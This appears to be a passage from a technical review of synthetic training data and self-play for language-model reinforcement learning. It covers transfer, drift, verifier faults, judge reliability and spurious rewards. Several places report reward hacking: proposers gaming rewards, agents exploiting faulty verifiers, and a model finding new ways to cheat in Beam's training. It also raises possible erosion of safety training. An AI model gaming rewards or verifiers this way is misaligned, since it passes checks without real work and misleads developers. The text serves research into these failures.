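The improvement appeared on all four live sites, despite their adverts, delays and different layouts. However, the first model was trained only on a small amount of data from unrelated sites, just enough to teach it the agent's controls. The second was trained on that data and the replica data, so some of the gain may come from more browsing practice of any kind, rather than from practice on replicas of these particular sites. Training a model on replicas of four other sites, with the same number of attempts, would have separated the two explanations.

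The experiment also used imitation, and it shows that skills learned this way can carry over when the examples resemble the real work, which the templated arithmetic solutions did not. It didn't test whether reinforcement learning on the replicas would transfer as well.

Awadallah and colleagues also report a large gap in the opposite direction. Their earlier agent, Fara-7B, was trained only on the open web and completed 18.8% of tasks in six synthetic applications, such as email and a calendar. The new 9-billion-parameter agent, which was trained in those applications, completed 71.8%. But Fara-7B had learned to stop before irreversible actions such as submitting a form, so some of its failures may be due to this behaviour rather than a lack of skill.

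### A method that disappears on harder problems

A model can learn a sound method and still stop using it when the problems change. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) shows this with a task in which the prompt contains an output and a short Python function that turns one string of digits into another. The model must find several different inputs that produce that output, without running the code.

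One of Pang and Wang's functions replaces each digit with its difference from the next one, ignoring the sign, and compares the last digit with the first. Suppose the output is 213 and the task is to find an input that produces it. If the first input digit is 0, the second must be 2, and the third must be 1 or 3. The last difference rules out 1, so 023 is a solution. Adding 1 to every digit gives another, 134. Pang and Wang call working out the input this way *derivation*. The alternative, *enumeration*, is to guess whole strings and check each one, with 1,000 possible strings for three digits and 10 billion for ten.

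One study trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 18 functions and tested it on six others. In training, the outputs had four to six digits and the model had to find two inputs. The harder tests required three to six inputs, used outputs of six to ten digits, or combined both changes. A fourth test used functions whose inputs and outputs differ in length. Gemini 3 Flash labelled the method used in each response, and its labels matched human labels on 96 of 100 samples.

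On new functions with the familiar settings, the model scored about 91% and used derivation in 85% of its responses. It still scored above 80% when the only change was that it had to find more inputs. On the other three tests, it used derivation less than half the time, and its accuracy fell to 6% when the length changed. In most failures, it kept listing candidate strings until it ran out of space.

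The failure is closest to learning patterns specific to the generator, because the model used derivation reliably only at the lengths it had practised. Memorisation can't explain the failure, because the model handled new functions well and its 200 training steps used only about 3,200 problems. The model didn't rely on a shortcut either, since derivation is the right method.

The most effective remedy was to make half of the training problems reversible, with only one input for each output, even though the test always asks for several inputs. One such function reverses the string and adds 1 to every digit. Over three runs on the change of length, the share of responses that used derivation rose from 48% to 93%, and accuracy rose from 5% to 22%.

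More frequent use of derivation explains only part of that gain. If derivation produced every correct answer, it succeeded about 11% of the time in the original model and 23% in the new one. The reversible problems therefore seem to have made derivation both more common and more reliable, though it still usually failed.

Pang and Wang explain the preference for derivation in terms of information. If $|\mathcal{Y}|$ answers are possible and $|\mathcal{Y}^*|$ of them are correct, the model needs

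$$D = \log_2 \frac{|\mathcal{Y}|}{|\mathcal{Y}^*|}$$

bits to find a correct one. A four-digit input with a single solution takes 13.3 bits. Working out one digit supplies 3.3 of them, while rejecting one wrong guess supplies about 0.00014. Problems that demand more bits, or leave less space to find them in, should therefore favour derivation.

The paper also proves that, with large groups, GRPO on average credits each piece of text with the change it makes to the chance of success. That result holds for any task, so it doesn't establish that derivation will win on this one. The better evidence comes from the other remedies:

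- Cutting the maximum response from about 8,000 tokens to 5,000 made derivation more common, as did forbidding certain digits in certain positions. Neither matched the reversible problems on overall accuracy.
- Adding more functions of the original kind, until there were as many as in the mixed set, did not help.
- Making three-quarters of the problems reversible gave the most derivation but lower accuracy than an even split. The model made more arithmetic slips and sometimes gave too few answers, because it had practised less on finding several.

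The failed attempt to add functions shows that counting generators can be a misleading way to measure variety. The new problems mattered here because they rewarded a different way of working.

The even mixture also transferred better to ordinary mathematics, averaging 39.8% over six benchmarks, compared with 35.9% for the original training and 35.1% for the untrained model. But much of that advantage comes from small contest sets, and on MATH-500 the even mixture scored slightly below the untrained model.

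All of this evidence comes from one base model, chosen because the task was neither too hard nor too easy for it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached only 27% on the familiar settings after training, while Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 98% within 20 steps. A developer could still use this approach by labelling the method in a sample of responses at several difficulty levels, because a change of method is an early sign that a good score won't last.

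### A clue that may not have become a shortcut

In Golden Goose's hidden-passage tasks, the right option is often the only one a person wrote, so a policy could learn to recognise human prose instead of following the argument. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* separates whether this clue exists from whether training makes a model use it.

The audit's first stage uses a simple classifier and needs no language model. The classifier uses only five surface statistics for each option, including the share of rare words and the variation in sentence length. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random original passage above a random distractor, so guessing gives 0.5. It scored 0.562 over 315,499 options, a real but weak signal, and about 0.58 in both mathematics and science.

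In programming it scored 0.416. In ten items checked by hand, every distractor was the original code with one small change, such as < in place of >, so there was almost no difference in style to detect. But a score that far below 0.5 on more than 111,000 options isn't chance, so the clue may be reversed in programming.

The second stage is an experiment with a control dataset, in which every option, right or wrong, goes through the same rewriting step to remove the difference in style. For code, the rewriting changes only names and layout, because a full paraphrase might repair the deliberate error. One copy of Qwen3-1.7B is then trained on the original data and another on the rewritten data, with the same number of questions in each.

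Both copies are tested first with every option rewritten, then with one distractor restored to its original wording. The *exploitation gap* is the drop in accuracy from the first version to the second. If training on the original data taught the model to use the clue, the copy trained on that data should show the larger gap.

| Training data | All options rewritten | One original distractor restored | Gap |
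|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.2% | 19.1% | 2.1 points |
| Rewritten | 23.3% | 20.7% | 2.7 points |

The gap was no larger for the model trained on the original data, but this is weak evidence that the clue is harmless. Neither model had learned to answer these four-option questions, on which random guessing would score 25%. Each trained for only 60 steps, with one run per dataset. The test had 900 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, more than twice the difference between the gaps.

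The test may also miss a preference for human prose, because a model wrote the restored distractor and a policy with that preference has no obvious reason to choose it. A better test would write a wrong option in the style of the human passages and check whether the policy chooses it. The two-stage design is still worth reusing, with a longer run and a policy that can do the task.

### Behaviours and skills in terminal agents

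Yao and colleagues distinguish a command-line agent's *skills*, such as writing a valid search command, from its *behaviours*, which are patterns over several turns, such as inspecting files before changing them or giving up on an approach that keeps failing. In their view, a model gets its skills from pretraining and imitation, while reinforcement learning mainly shapes its behaviours. Behaviours should transfer widely, because checking the result is as useful in data analysis as in debugging.

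Researchers labelled 60 skills in an 8-billion-parameter model's attempts at 589 tasks, before and after reinforcement learning. The pattern of which skills appeared together stayed similar after training (correlation 0.83). The pattern of which tasks used similar sets of skills changed much more (0.27), though two runs of the same model would also differ somewhat. A classifier given only the agent's behaviours ranked a solved task above an unsolved one 74% of the time. A classifier given only its skills did so about 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

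A behaviour can predict success or failure without causing it. For example, an agent will repeat itself when it is already stuck. Yao and colleagues therefore changed two behaviours directly. Rewarding the agent for checking its work before finishing made it check more often but didn't improve its scores. Penalising it for repeating nearly the same command with nearly the same result raised its scores.

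The account also predicts that training in a few subjects will help in others. Yao and colleagues took a model that had learned by imitation, trained it with reinforcement learning on about 800 tasks in debugging and systems work, then tested it in eight subjects.

| Training | Debugging | Systems | Data | Graphs | Security | All eight subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 43.5% | 26.2% | 29.2% | 28.1% | 21.9% | 32.3% |
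| Plus two subjects | 52.2% | 46.4% | 47.7% | 53.1% | 46.9% | 49.2% |
| Plus all eight | 54.3% | 52.4% | 56.9% | 68.8% | 40.6% | 53.9% |

Two subjects produced more than three-quarters of the overall gain, and the model improved in every subject it was not trained on. But all these tasks came from one synthetic collection, TMax, so they may share the same patterns. Outside benchmarks are a better test, and the full training recipe raised the model's average score on four of them from 12.5% to 19.4%.

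If behaviours transfer between tasks, a faulty verifier can teach a bad habit that the agent carries to other tasks. This concern led to RIVER, a recipe that combines the penalty for repetition with strict filtering of the environments. GPT-5.4 read the instructions, verifier and setup files of 14,399 TMax environments and classified only 35.8% as sound. The most common fault, found in 40.4%, was a verifier that would accept work that doesn't solve the task. GPT-5.4 then attempted each sound environment twice, and removing those it never solved left about 3,500.

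Yao and colleagues trained four Qwen models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on the filtered set and compared them with models trained on the full set. The filtered set had less than 30% of the environments, but the gain from reinforcement learning was on average 106% larger on Terminal-Bench-Lite and 30% larger on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The figures for the full set come from TMax's own report, and the training set-ups differed slightly. The filter also removed very hard tasks along with faulty ones, so the improvement may not come entirely from better verifiers.

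The filtered set probably still contains many faulty environments. When Claude Opus 4.8 judged a sample without seeing the earlier labels, it rated 94 of 105 rejected environments as faulty, but only 6 of 15 accepted ones as sound.

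## How self-generated training data degrades over rounds

In self-play, the model trained in one round writes or labels the tasks for the next, so its faults can grow over rounds, unlike the faults in a fixed set of environments. *Drift* is a round-by-round shift in the generated tasks or labels away from what is useful or correct. The tasks may become trivial or repeat one skill in new words, the labels may become less accurate, or the model writing the tasks may learn to earn its reward without making them useful.

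### An early peak, then a decline

The best-documented case is R-Zero, the self-play method that labels each problem with the solver's most common answer. Three groups ran it on Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model without instruction training. Their papers are *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) and *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026).

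| Run | Before training | Peak | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Questioning the Questions*, seven mathematics benchmarks | 46.2% | 49.1% (round 3) | 34.6% (round 10) |
| *R-Diverse*, the same seven | 42.6% | 49.1% (round 3) | 42.9% (round 5) |
| *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, held-out MATH problems | Not reported | 43.0% (round 4) | 28.9% (round 15) |

The same untrained model scored 46.2% in one evaluation and 42.6% in another, so how scores change over rounds is more informative than the scores themselves. All three runs peaked early and then lost most or all of their gains. An 8-billion-parameter model in the *R-Diverse* experiments declined less, from 54.7% to 53.1% by round 5.

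Bad tasks may not be the only cause. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) trained 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on programming-contest problems in ten consecutive runs of 20 steps. Accuracy peaked within tens of steps and then fell, sometimes almost to zero, although the problems and correctness check stayed the same. Penalties for moving away from earlier weights or outputs did not prevent this. Most of these runs used REINFORCE, a simpler method than GRPO, but one of three GRPO runs with extra controls also collapsed. A developer therefore needs a comparison run on fixed, sound tasks before attributing a decline entirely to drift.

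### Four forms of drift

The evidence that tasks become trivial is the weakest. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, point out that Absolute Zero's proposer tended to write programs that return their input. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, measured the supply of useful tasks in a similar loop. The solver learned quickly until about step 160, then more slowly from stored tasks until step 440, and then stopped improving. By then, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks qualified for training. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty requirement, but do not separate tasks that were too easy from those that were too hard.

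Repetition is better documented. Li, Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, to sort samples of 200 R-Zero training questions by the underlying mathematical task. The five most common types made up 17% of the sample in round 1 and 69% in round 5. R-Zero's penalty for repetition is based only on shared wording, so a problem about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits can return as one about cars and their wheels.

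R-Zero penalises each question by the size of its group of similar questions divided by the batch size. If 220 of 500 questions were of one type and R-Zero grouped them together, each would get a penalty of 0.44. In Li, Huang and colleagues' sample, however, R-Zero split the most common type into 22 groups. Splitting the 220 questions evenly into that many groups would cut the penalty to 0.02. R-Zero also compares questions only within the current batch, so repeating questions from earlier rounds adds no penalty. In Li, He and colleagues' R-Zero run, a model judge classed 71% of new questions as duplicates of earlier ones at first and 84% later, while the measured penalty fell.

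Labels can become less accurate even on sound questions. Li, Huang and colleagues compared R-Zero's majority answers with answers that GPT-5.6-Sol derived and checked. By round 10, only 2.06% of the labels on valid questions (about 2 of 97) were right. The count treats missing and unresolved answers as wrong, so some labels counted as wrong may have been absent.

The proposer can also exploit its reward, as when CompassPlay's proposer learned to copy theorems. R-Zero's reward is highest when half of the solver's answers agree, which can also happen when a question is ambiguous. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in round 1 to 39.5% in round 5. R-Zero then filters questions by difficulty, keeping those with an agreement rate between 30% and 80%. Only 27.6% of the questions it kept were valid, so the filter made the training data worse.

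To test whether invalid questions matter, Li, Huang and colleagues trained the model on two sets of 1,273 questions. One set contained 766 valid and 507 invalid questions, and the other replaced the invalid questions with repaired versions. The model scored 46.2% before training, 46.5% after training on the set with invalid questions, and 49.9% after training on the repaired set. The invalid questions therefore removed nearly all the benefit of training. No run used only the 766 valid questions, so the experiment does not show whether the invalid ones did harm or merely took the place of useful ones.

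### How a vote locks in a mistake

In the earlier prime-number example, the solver answers 78 in five of eight attempts and the correct 77 in the other three. The majority vote makes 78 the label, so training rewards the wrong answer.

Training then makes 78 more common, which makes the next vote more likely to choose it. If the attempts are independent and 77 and 78 are the only answers, the chances are:

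| Chance that an attempt gives 78 | Vote chooses 78 | Tie | Vote chooses 77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62.5% | 65% | 21% | 14% |
| 75% | 89% | 9% | 3% |
| 90% | 99.5% | 0.5% | Under 0.1% |

If a model has a 90% chance of giving the same wrong answer on each attempt, there is an 81% chance that at least seven of eight attempts will agree on it. R-Zero's filter then drops the question as too easy, so the mistake goes uncorrected.

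Training on the solver's most common answer helps when that answer is right, even if it falls short of a majority. If 14% of attempts are right and the rest are spread over many different wrong answers, the vote can still choose correctly. R-Zero may improve early on because voting first strengthens answers that the solver already tends to get right. The harm may then grow as the answers to the remaining questions become more doubtful.

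### What carries over from model collapse

Older theoretical work examines *model collapse*, in which models trained on earlier models' output gradually lose quality and variety. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main results. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that repeated training of this kind can erase rare patterns. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that the error can stay bounded if developers keep the original real data and add synthetic data to it. Feng and colleagues later showed that selecting data with a verifier can prevent collapse.

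Reinforcement learning with a reliable verifier breaks some of the assumptions behind the original result, but not all of them.

| Assumption | Does it hold with a reliable verifier? |
|---|---|
| The model learns to reproduce wrong samples as well as right ones | No, because wrong answers get a lower reward |
| No outside information enters the loop | No, because each verdict adds some |
| New data replaces old data | Often, unless the developer keeps and reuses earlier tasks |
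| Rare kinds of data can disappear by chance | Yes, because a verifier checks correctness and not variety |

If a kind of task makes up 1% of what the proposer writes, a round of 200 tasks has a 13% chance of containing none of that kind. The verifier cannot restore the missing tasks. Voting gives even less protection, because its labels come from the same model as the answers.

Wang, Li and colleagues measured the loss of variety in their R-Zero run using eight attempts at each of 500 problems. Between rounds 4 and 15, the share of problems the model solved at least once fell from 75.4% to 55.6%, and the number of distinct correct solutions per problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4.

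An average score can also hide losses in particular skills. Luo and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate accumulated synthetic answers to school arithmetic problems. The model improved at some skills it was already good at, such as problems about money, and got worse at weak ones, such as algebra and scheduling. A stronger model had checked the answers, so correct labels alone did not prevent the decline.

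### Loops that level off

Some loops improve and then level off. *RemoteZero* (2026) trained a model on a geospatial reasoning task for six rounds without labels. Test accuracy rose from 63.2% after the first round to 71.3% after the sixth, when it seemed close to leveling off. When the researchers repeatedly doubled the query pool, accuracy continued to rise, which suggests that the fixed query pool had caused much of the plateau.

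*MM-Zero* (2026) reports continued gains over five rounds for an 8-billion-parameter model that reasons about images. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), the accuracy of the model's own labels rose over three rounds, even as the questions became harder. But when Yu, Mou and colleagues continued training with the same method in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026), they found little or no further gain after the third round, and some losses. R-Zero also seemed to work well for three rounds, so experiments this short cannot rule out a later decline.

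### What a closed loop can still learn

Liu, Qi and colleagues argue that self-play stalls because any loop with no outside source can only rearrange information the model already holds, though the new arrangement may be easier to learn from. Similarly, the calculus generator turns easy differentiation into practice at integration, which is harder.

To define *learnable information*, they consider all the predictive models $P$ that fit within a fixed limit on size and computation. For data $X$, they choose the one that minimises

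$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

The first term is the length of the model's description. For the best model, this length is called *epiplexity* and measures the reusable patterns in the data. The second term measures what remains unpredictable. A thousand copies of one sum score low on both terms because a short rule predicts them all. Random digits are unpredictable but contain no pattern to learn. Useful training data has many patterns that the model can learn, and a larger model may learn patterns that look like noise to a smaller one.

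On this account, a loop keeps improving only if each round supplies more learnable information than the last. Liu, Qi and colleagues propose three conditions for sustaining that improvement. First, writing and checking tasks must be easier than solving them, and both must improve as the solver does. Second, the model's size or thinking time must grow. Third, the loop must include a search for new material.

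One study estimated epiplexity, a measure of the learnable information in data, for Absolute Zero's three kinds of coding task. It added up how much better a model predicted the data after training than when it first saw the data. Writing a program from examples had much higher epiplexity than predicting a program's inputs or outputs. Over repeated rounds of self-play, epiplexity fluctuated sharply instead of rising, and the solver eventually got worse.

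That result is consistent with the theory but is only a weak test of it. Learnable information did not rise steadily in any run, so the experiment cannot show that such a rise would have kept the solver improving. It also did not test the three proposed conditions. Liu, Qi and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern can be learnable without being useful for the task.

Wang, Li and colleagues use a simpler measure under a similar name. They train a small language model on the data from one round, then test how well it predicts the data from the next. If $\bar\ell(D)$ is its average prediction error on dataset $D$, the gain in round $t$ is

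$$C_t = \bar\ell(D_t) - \bar\ell(D_{t-1})$$

$C_t$ measures unfamiliarity more than learnable information, since random text would score highly. It can also miss a loss of variety. Suppose one round is half algebra and half geometry, and the small model predicts both equally well. If the next round is all algebra, $C_t$ is zero, just as if nothing had changed.

The measure still worked as a warning in the experiments. In the R-Zero run, it reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked, while four common measures of reward and variety gave no clear signal. Across six self-play and self-training runs, it fell below the warning level one to four rounds before the peak. Stopping after two consecutive low rounds gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% for training to the end. This was within 0.8 points of the best checkpoint and required no labelled test problems. The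 stopping rule limits the damage from drift but doesn't make a closed loop improve for longer.

### Remembering old tasks and comparing skills

R-Diverse changes R-Zero's penalty for repetition in two ways. It compares each new question with those from all earlier rounds, and it compares the methods needed to solve the questions instead of their wording. A coding model turns each question into a short Python program with neutral variable names, and another model converts the program into an embedding. A question about chickens and a question about cars then produce nearly the same program if they are solved the same way.

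The penalty depends on the highest similarity to any past question and the average similarity to all of them:

$$0.5\,[\text{highest} - 0.5]_+ + 0.5\,[\text{average} - 0.25]_+$$

The brackets turn negative values into zero. A question with a highest similarity of 0.8 and an average of 0.4 gets a penalty of 0.15 + 0.075 = 0.225. This is 45% of the maximum reward for difficulty, which is 0.5. About 30% of the solver's training data also comes from earlier rounds.

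In Li, He and colleagues' experiments, the 4-billion-parameter model improved in every round and reached 52.6% in round 5. It reached 49.6% without the memory and 50.5% without the comparison of skills. The share of duplicate questions fell from 59% to 53%. The questions became harder for the untrained model, which solved 47.5% of a sample from round 1 and 39.0% of one from round 5.

Li, Huang and colleagues later reran R-Diverse and found an advantage over R-Zero of 0.7 points instead of 3.5. Wang, Li and colleagues reproduced the larger advantage but reported that all the methods they followed for 15 rounds eventually declined, and R-Diverse was among their baselines. More varied questions may postpone the decline without removing its cause.

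### Questioning the questions

R-Quest, the method in *Questioning the Questions*, also tries to remove invalid questions. GPT-5.6-Sol first labels a sample of R-Zero's questions as valid or invalid and answers the valid ones. The solver learns from this sample to reply "INVALID" when a question has missing or contradictory information. During self-play, the solver judges each new question nine times. If more than half of the replies are "INVALID", the proposer gets a negative reward and the question stays out of training.

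To detect repetition, a frozen copy of the starting model compares each question with eight others from the same batch. A single match removes the proposer's reward for difficulty. If 10% of the other questions are of the same type, a question has about a 43% chance of passing (0.9⁸). At 30%, the chance falls to 6%. Using 16 comparisons reduced repetition further but gave lower scores, perhaps because it also blocked harder versions of familiar problems.

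Li, Huang and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen3-4B-Base, taking each one's best average over seven mathematics benchmarks in five rounds:

| Method | Best average |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 46.2% |
| R-Zero | 49.1% |
| R-Diverse | 49.8% |
| R-Quest without the validity check | 50.3% |
| R-Quest without the repetition check | 51.0% |
| R-Quest | 51.6% |

Over ten rounds, the model's performance eventually collapsed without the validity check but declined only mildly without the repetition check. The full method avoided R-Zero's fall, scoring 51.9% in round 10, but it gained only 0.3 points after round 5.

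At least 94.5% of R-Quest's questions were valid from round 4 onwards. By round 10, its majority answers were correct on 54.7% of the valid questions, compared with 2.06% for R-Zero, but R-Quest's labels were still far from reliable. R-Quest also needs help from a stronger model before self-play begins, so its success does not show that a fully closed loop can sustain itself.

### Running the tasks as code

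Pu and colleagues tested a *gate* like Absolute Zero's, which admits a program only if it runs without errors and gives the same output when run twice. They combined it with different rewards on a 4-billion-parameter model that had to predict the output of Python programs. They repeated the experiment in a simple artificial language where each program has only one possible output.

| Proposer's and solver's rewards | Python, gate on | Python, gate off | Artificial language, gate on | Artificial language, gate off |
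|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on the program's real output | 71% | 0.2% | 61% | 50% |
| Based on the model's own answers | 67% | 0.7% | 60% | 18% |

The untrained model scored about 14% in Python and 53% in the artificial language. Even the reward based on the model's own answers worked with the gate on, but both rewards failed in Python when it was off. The proposer wrote Python programs whose output varied between runs, so even the real output became an unreliable reference for scoring answers. The artificial language ruled out such programs, and there only the reward based on the model's own answers caused a collapse without the gate, because the solver had learned to give consistent answers whether or not they were correct.

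Pu and colleagues conclude that the choice of tasks matters more than the reward. The evidence is strong for this loop, but this kind of gate can't check word problems like R-Zero's, which have no program to run. The tests also covered only one model and at most 700 training steps, which is too little to show that the gate prevents every later decline.

A low rate of wrongly accepted programs can be hard to notice. When the gate accepted 5% of the programs that should have failed, test accuracy stayed at 67%, but the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. When it accepted 40%, accuracy on the trained skill fell to 0.4%, but an average that included other coding tasks was still slightly above its starting level. Random errors on fixed tasks mostly slow learning, as the earlier experiments on verifiers showed. In self-play, these errors also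 affect which tasks the proposer writes next, so a developer should test the trained skill separately.

### Documents and fresh human data

Outside material can supply kinds of tasks that the proposer would not write on its own. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* keeps human problems in the training pool and selects medium-difficulty problems from both the human and generated sets. It also describes SPICE, a method that bases questions and answers on retrieved documents. The solver's answers can then be compared with document-based answers instead of its own earlier ones, but the proposer can still misread the documents.

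Yu, Mou and colleagues measured how outside examples affect the variety of generated requests, using a score that estimates the number of distinct kinds of request in a set. A thousand requests written without examples scored at most 12.0 across the models tested. Requests written from prompts that drew on a whole set of human-written instructions scored 29.1. This is good evidence that examples broaden what a proposer writes, but the researchers did not train a solver on the results.

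More direct evidence supports adding fresh problems after a loop stalls. Wang, Li and colleagues added outside samples that resembled the model's failures and differed from its earlier training data. Their method's mathematics average rose from 53.6% to 55.7%. Some of that gain may come from the further training rather than the new data, but choosing samples this way also beat choosing the same number at random.

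*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) reviewed the debate over model collapse and found no established answer to how much outside data a self-training loop needs. Developers with executable tasks should start with a strict filter on what enters the training data. Where labels come from votes, checking for invalid questions should take priority over checking for variety, and a supply of fresh problems is safer than relying on either check alone.

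### Loss of safety training

Self-play could also weaken a model's safety training, because a reward for correct answers gives no credit for refusing harmful requests or avoiding dangerous reasoning. Yu, Mou and colleagues warn that repeated rounds could strengthen unsafe reasoning, such as the alarming passage from Absolute Zero's Llama model, but they do not measure whether this happens. Chen and colleagues cite work that found safety declining in self-evolving agents without any attacker, but it covers a broader class of systems than the loops described here.

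The R-Zero experiments can't show whether training on self-generated data weakens a model's safeguards, because they mostly start from base models, which have had little safety training. A useful test would start from a safety-trained model and measure harmful compliance and unnecessary refusals after every round. It would also need a comparison run on a fixed set of human-written tasks, because ordinary reinforcement learning might weaken the same safeguards.

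## Evaluating a synthetic data pipeline

Evaluation has two stages. The developer first measures the generated tasks, which can reveal many faults before training starts. The developer then compares models trained on the tasks with models trained in other ways, because only a controlled training run can show whether models learn anything from the tasks.

### Measuring the tasks before training

Five measurements are useful at this stage, each with a limited use.

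| Measurement | What it helps to predict | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | The cost of generating more tasks | Whether the surviving tasks are sound |
| Solvability | Whether any attempt can earn the reward | Whether wrong attempts can earn it too |
| Spread of pass rates | The share of silent groups early in training | Whether the skill is useful elsewhere |
| Variety of skills | Repetition and obvious gaps | Whether filling a gap would raise scores |
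| Verifier accuracy on a hand-checked sample | The share of wrong rewards at the start | Errors that appear as the model changes |

Yield is easy to misread because a strict filter and a bad generator both lower it. *Terminal-World* (Cheng, Wang et al., 2026) builds command-line tasks from "skills", written instructions that people share for agents to follow. Of the 10,000 skills collected, 8,520 passed a rule based on names, and a language model gave top marks to 3,025 of those. The team then kept the 1,000 with the most downloads. The final yield of 10% partly reflects a quota, since the last step removed skills for having fewer downloads, not for being faulty. The count after each filter is more informative than the overall yield.

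A reference solution that earns the reward is only a first check that a task is solvable. It follows a single path, so it can succeed in an environment that lacks a tool most agents would need. Attempts by a strong model can reveal the missing tool, but discarding every task the model fails also removes some sound ones. A model that solves a task 20% of the time has a 41% chance of failing all four of four attempts.

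Variety is harder to measure. In their survey of agent environments, Li and colleagues report that methods for checking correctness are well established, but they find much less research on diversity, complexity and realism. *Agent World Model* compared the code of its 1,000 environments and found no pair with near-duplicate functions at the chosen threshold. This rules out copied code, but two simulated shops with entirely different code may both require an agent to do little more than look up a record. Labelling each task with the skills it needs takes longer but gives a more useful measure of variety.

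People need to check a random sample of tasks by hand for faulty verifiers. If they find 10 among 100 tasks, the true rate is probably between 6% and 17%. If they find none among 50, the rate could still be as high as 6%.

### How far to trust a model's rating of a task

Nobody can read 20,000 tasks closely, so models do most of the rating. Suppose a model judge correctly classifies 85% of sound tasks and 85% of faulty ones. The share of faulty tasks among those it keeps is 7% if 30% of the candidates are faulty, and 21% if 60% are. A 60% fault rate is realistic, since the audit behind RIVER rated only about a third of its environments as sound.

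An accuracy of 85% is also realistic for a model judge. In *ParaAgent* (2026), a model judge agreed with people on 89% of verdicts about the quality of 100 agent trajectories, 83% about their faithfulness and 81% about their usefulness. But these rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often people gave each verdict. If people approve 80 of 100 trajectories, a judge that approves everything agrees with them 80% of the time. The judge in *ParaAgent* also rated completed attempts. Rating a task is probably harder, because the judge has to anticipate solutions that no one has written yet.

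Consistent scores do not show that a judge is accurate, because it can repeat the same mistake every time. *Agent World Model* had three judges rate 100 trajectories five times each and reported high reliability. *Thomson* (2026), which describes models trained partly on drafting and transactional work, screens its judges for consistency but warns that this does not establish agreement with experts. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), a judge with 235 billion parameters gave high scores to predictions that showed no real understanding of the environment.

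A judge that supplies rewards must also distinguish between the attempts within a group. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures this by the share of pairs with equal rewards. If six of eight attempts score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied. A low share means the judge provides a signal, though the signal may be wrong.

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that ranking judges by their accuracy on its benchmark gave the same order as ranking them by the performance of the phone agents they were used to train. This supports testing a judge before using it, although these judges rated attempts rather than tasks. A model's ratings of tasks are good enough to filter out those with obvious faults and to decide which ones people should check first, but they can't replace a hand-checked sample.

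### Beam: a pool that kept shrinking

Reflection AI released the weights of Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters, in November 2026. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes four weeks of reinforcement learning with more than 100 million rollouts. The company gathered several million tasks from open collections, vendors and its own generators, then cut them to nearly one million. If the rollouts were spread evenly, each task would get about 100.

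The quality standard was "zero noise" in the rewards. A task had to contain all the necessary information, its verifier had to give the same answer the same reward every time, and only a real solution could earn a reward. A physics question with the stored answer 3.5 m/s failed this standard because judges graded the answers 3.51 m/s and 351 cm/s inconsistently. The team rewrote such questions to specify units and precision.

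Reflection AI also dropped questions on which a weak model did better than a strong one, since the stored answer was probably wrong. It removed yes/no questions and those with unusually common answers, such as 0, 1 or π, because they are easy to guess. It kept a command-line task only if the reference solution earned the reward in all five runs and a script that did nothing failed in all five. An adversarial agent then tried to earn the reward without doing the work, and the team removed every task on which it succeeded.

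The review of software tasks was particularly strict. A model judged each task on three criteria, with three separate calls per criterion, and a single negative verdict was enough to reject the task. If each call wrongly rejected a sound task 5% of the time, and the errors were independent, the nine calls would remove 37% of sound tasks. That loss is acceptable with millions of candidate tasks, but not with 500 that were expensive to make. For command-line tasks, Reflection AI also had expert annotators check the automated ratings and revised the criteria where the two disagreed.

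The company defines a task's difficulty by the pass rate of the model it is training, and the team looked for misleading pass rates. An answer leaked in the question makes a task look easy, while a blocked website, a tight memory limit or a formatting error makes it look hard. A pass rate from another model, or from the same model with different settings, may therefore be a poor guide to difficulty.

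After each round of experiments, the team read rollouts and removed more tasks, including those where the model had found a new way to cheat. "Zero noise" was therefore an aim, not a measured result, and model judges still graded the science answers. Some evidence suggests that the training transferred. Beam's score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 between the 27% and 83% marks of the run, though it had trained on no search or browsing tasks by then. Measuring how much the filtering contributed would require a second run on the unfiltered pool.

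### Improvement from random rewards

Two papers from 2025 showed that a training run without a control can be badly misleading. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the same mathematics problems under five different rewards. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 after 300 steps |
|---|---|
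| The correct answer | +29.1 points |
| The model's most common answer before training | +27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gave | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | +13.8 |

Rewards decided by coin toss contained no information about mathematics, but they produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. A developer who trained this model on worthless synthetic tasks could have reported a gain of 20 points.

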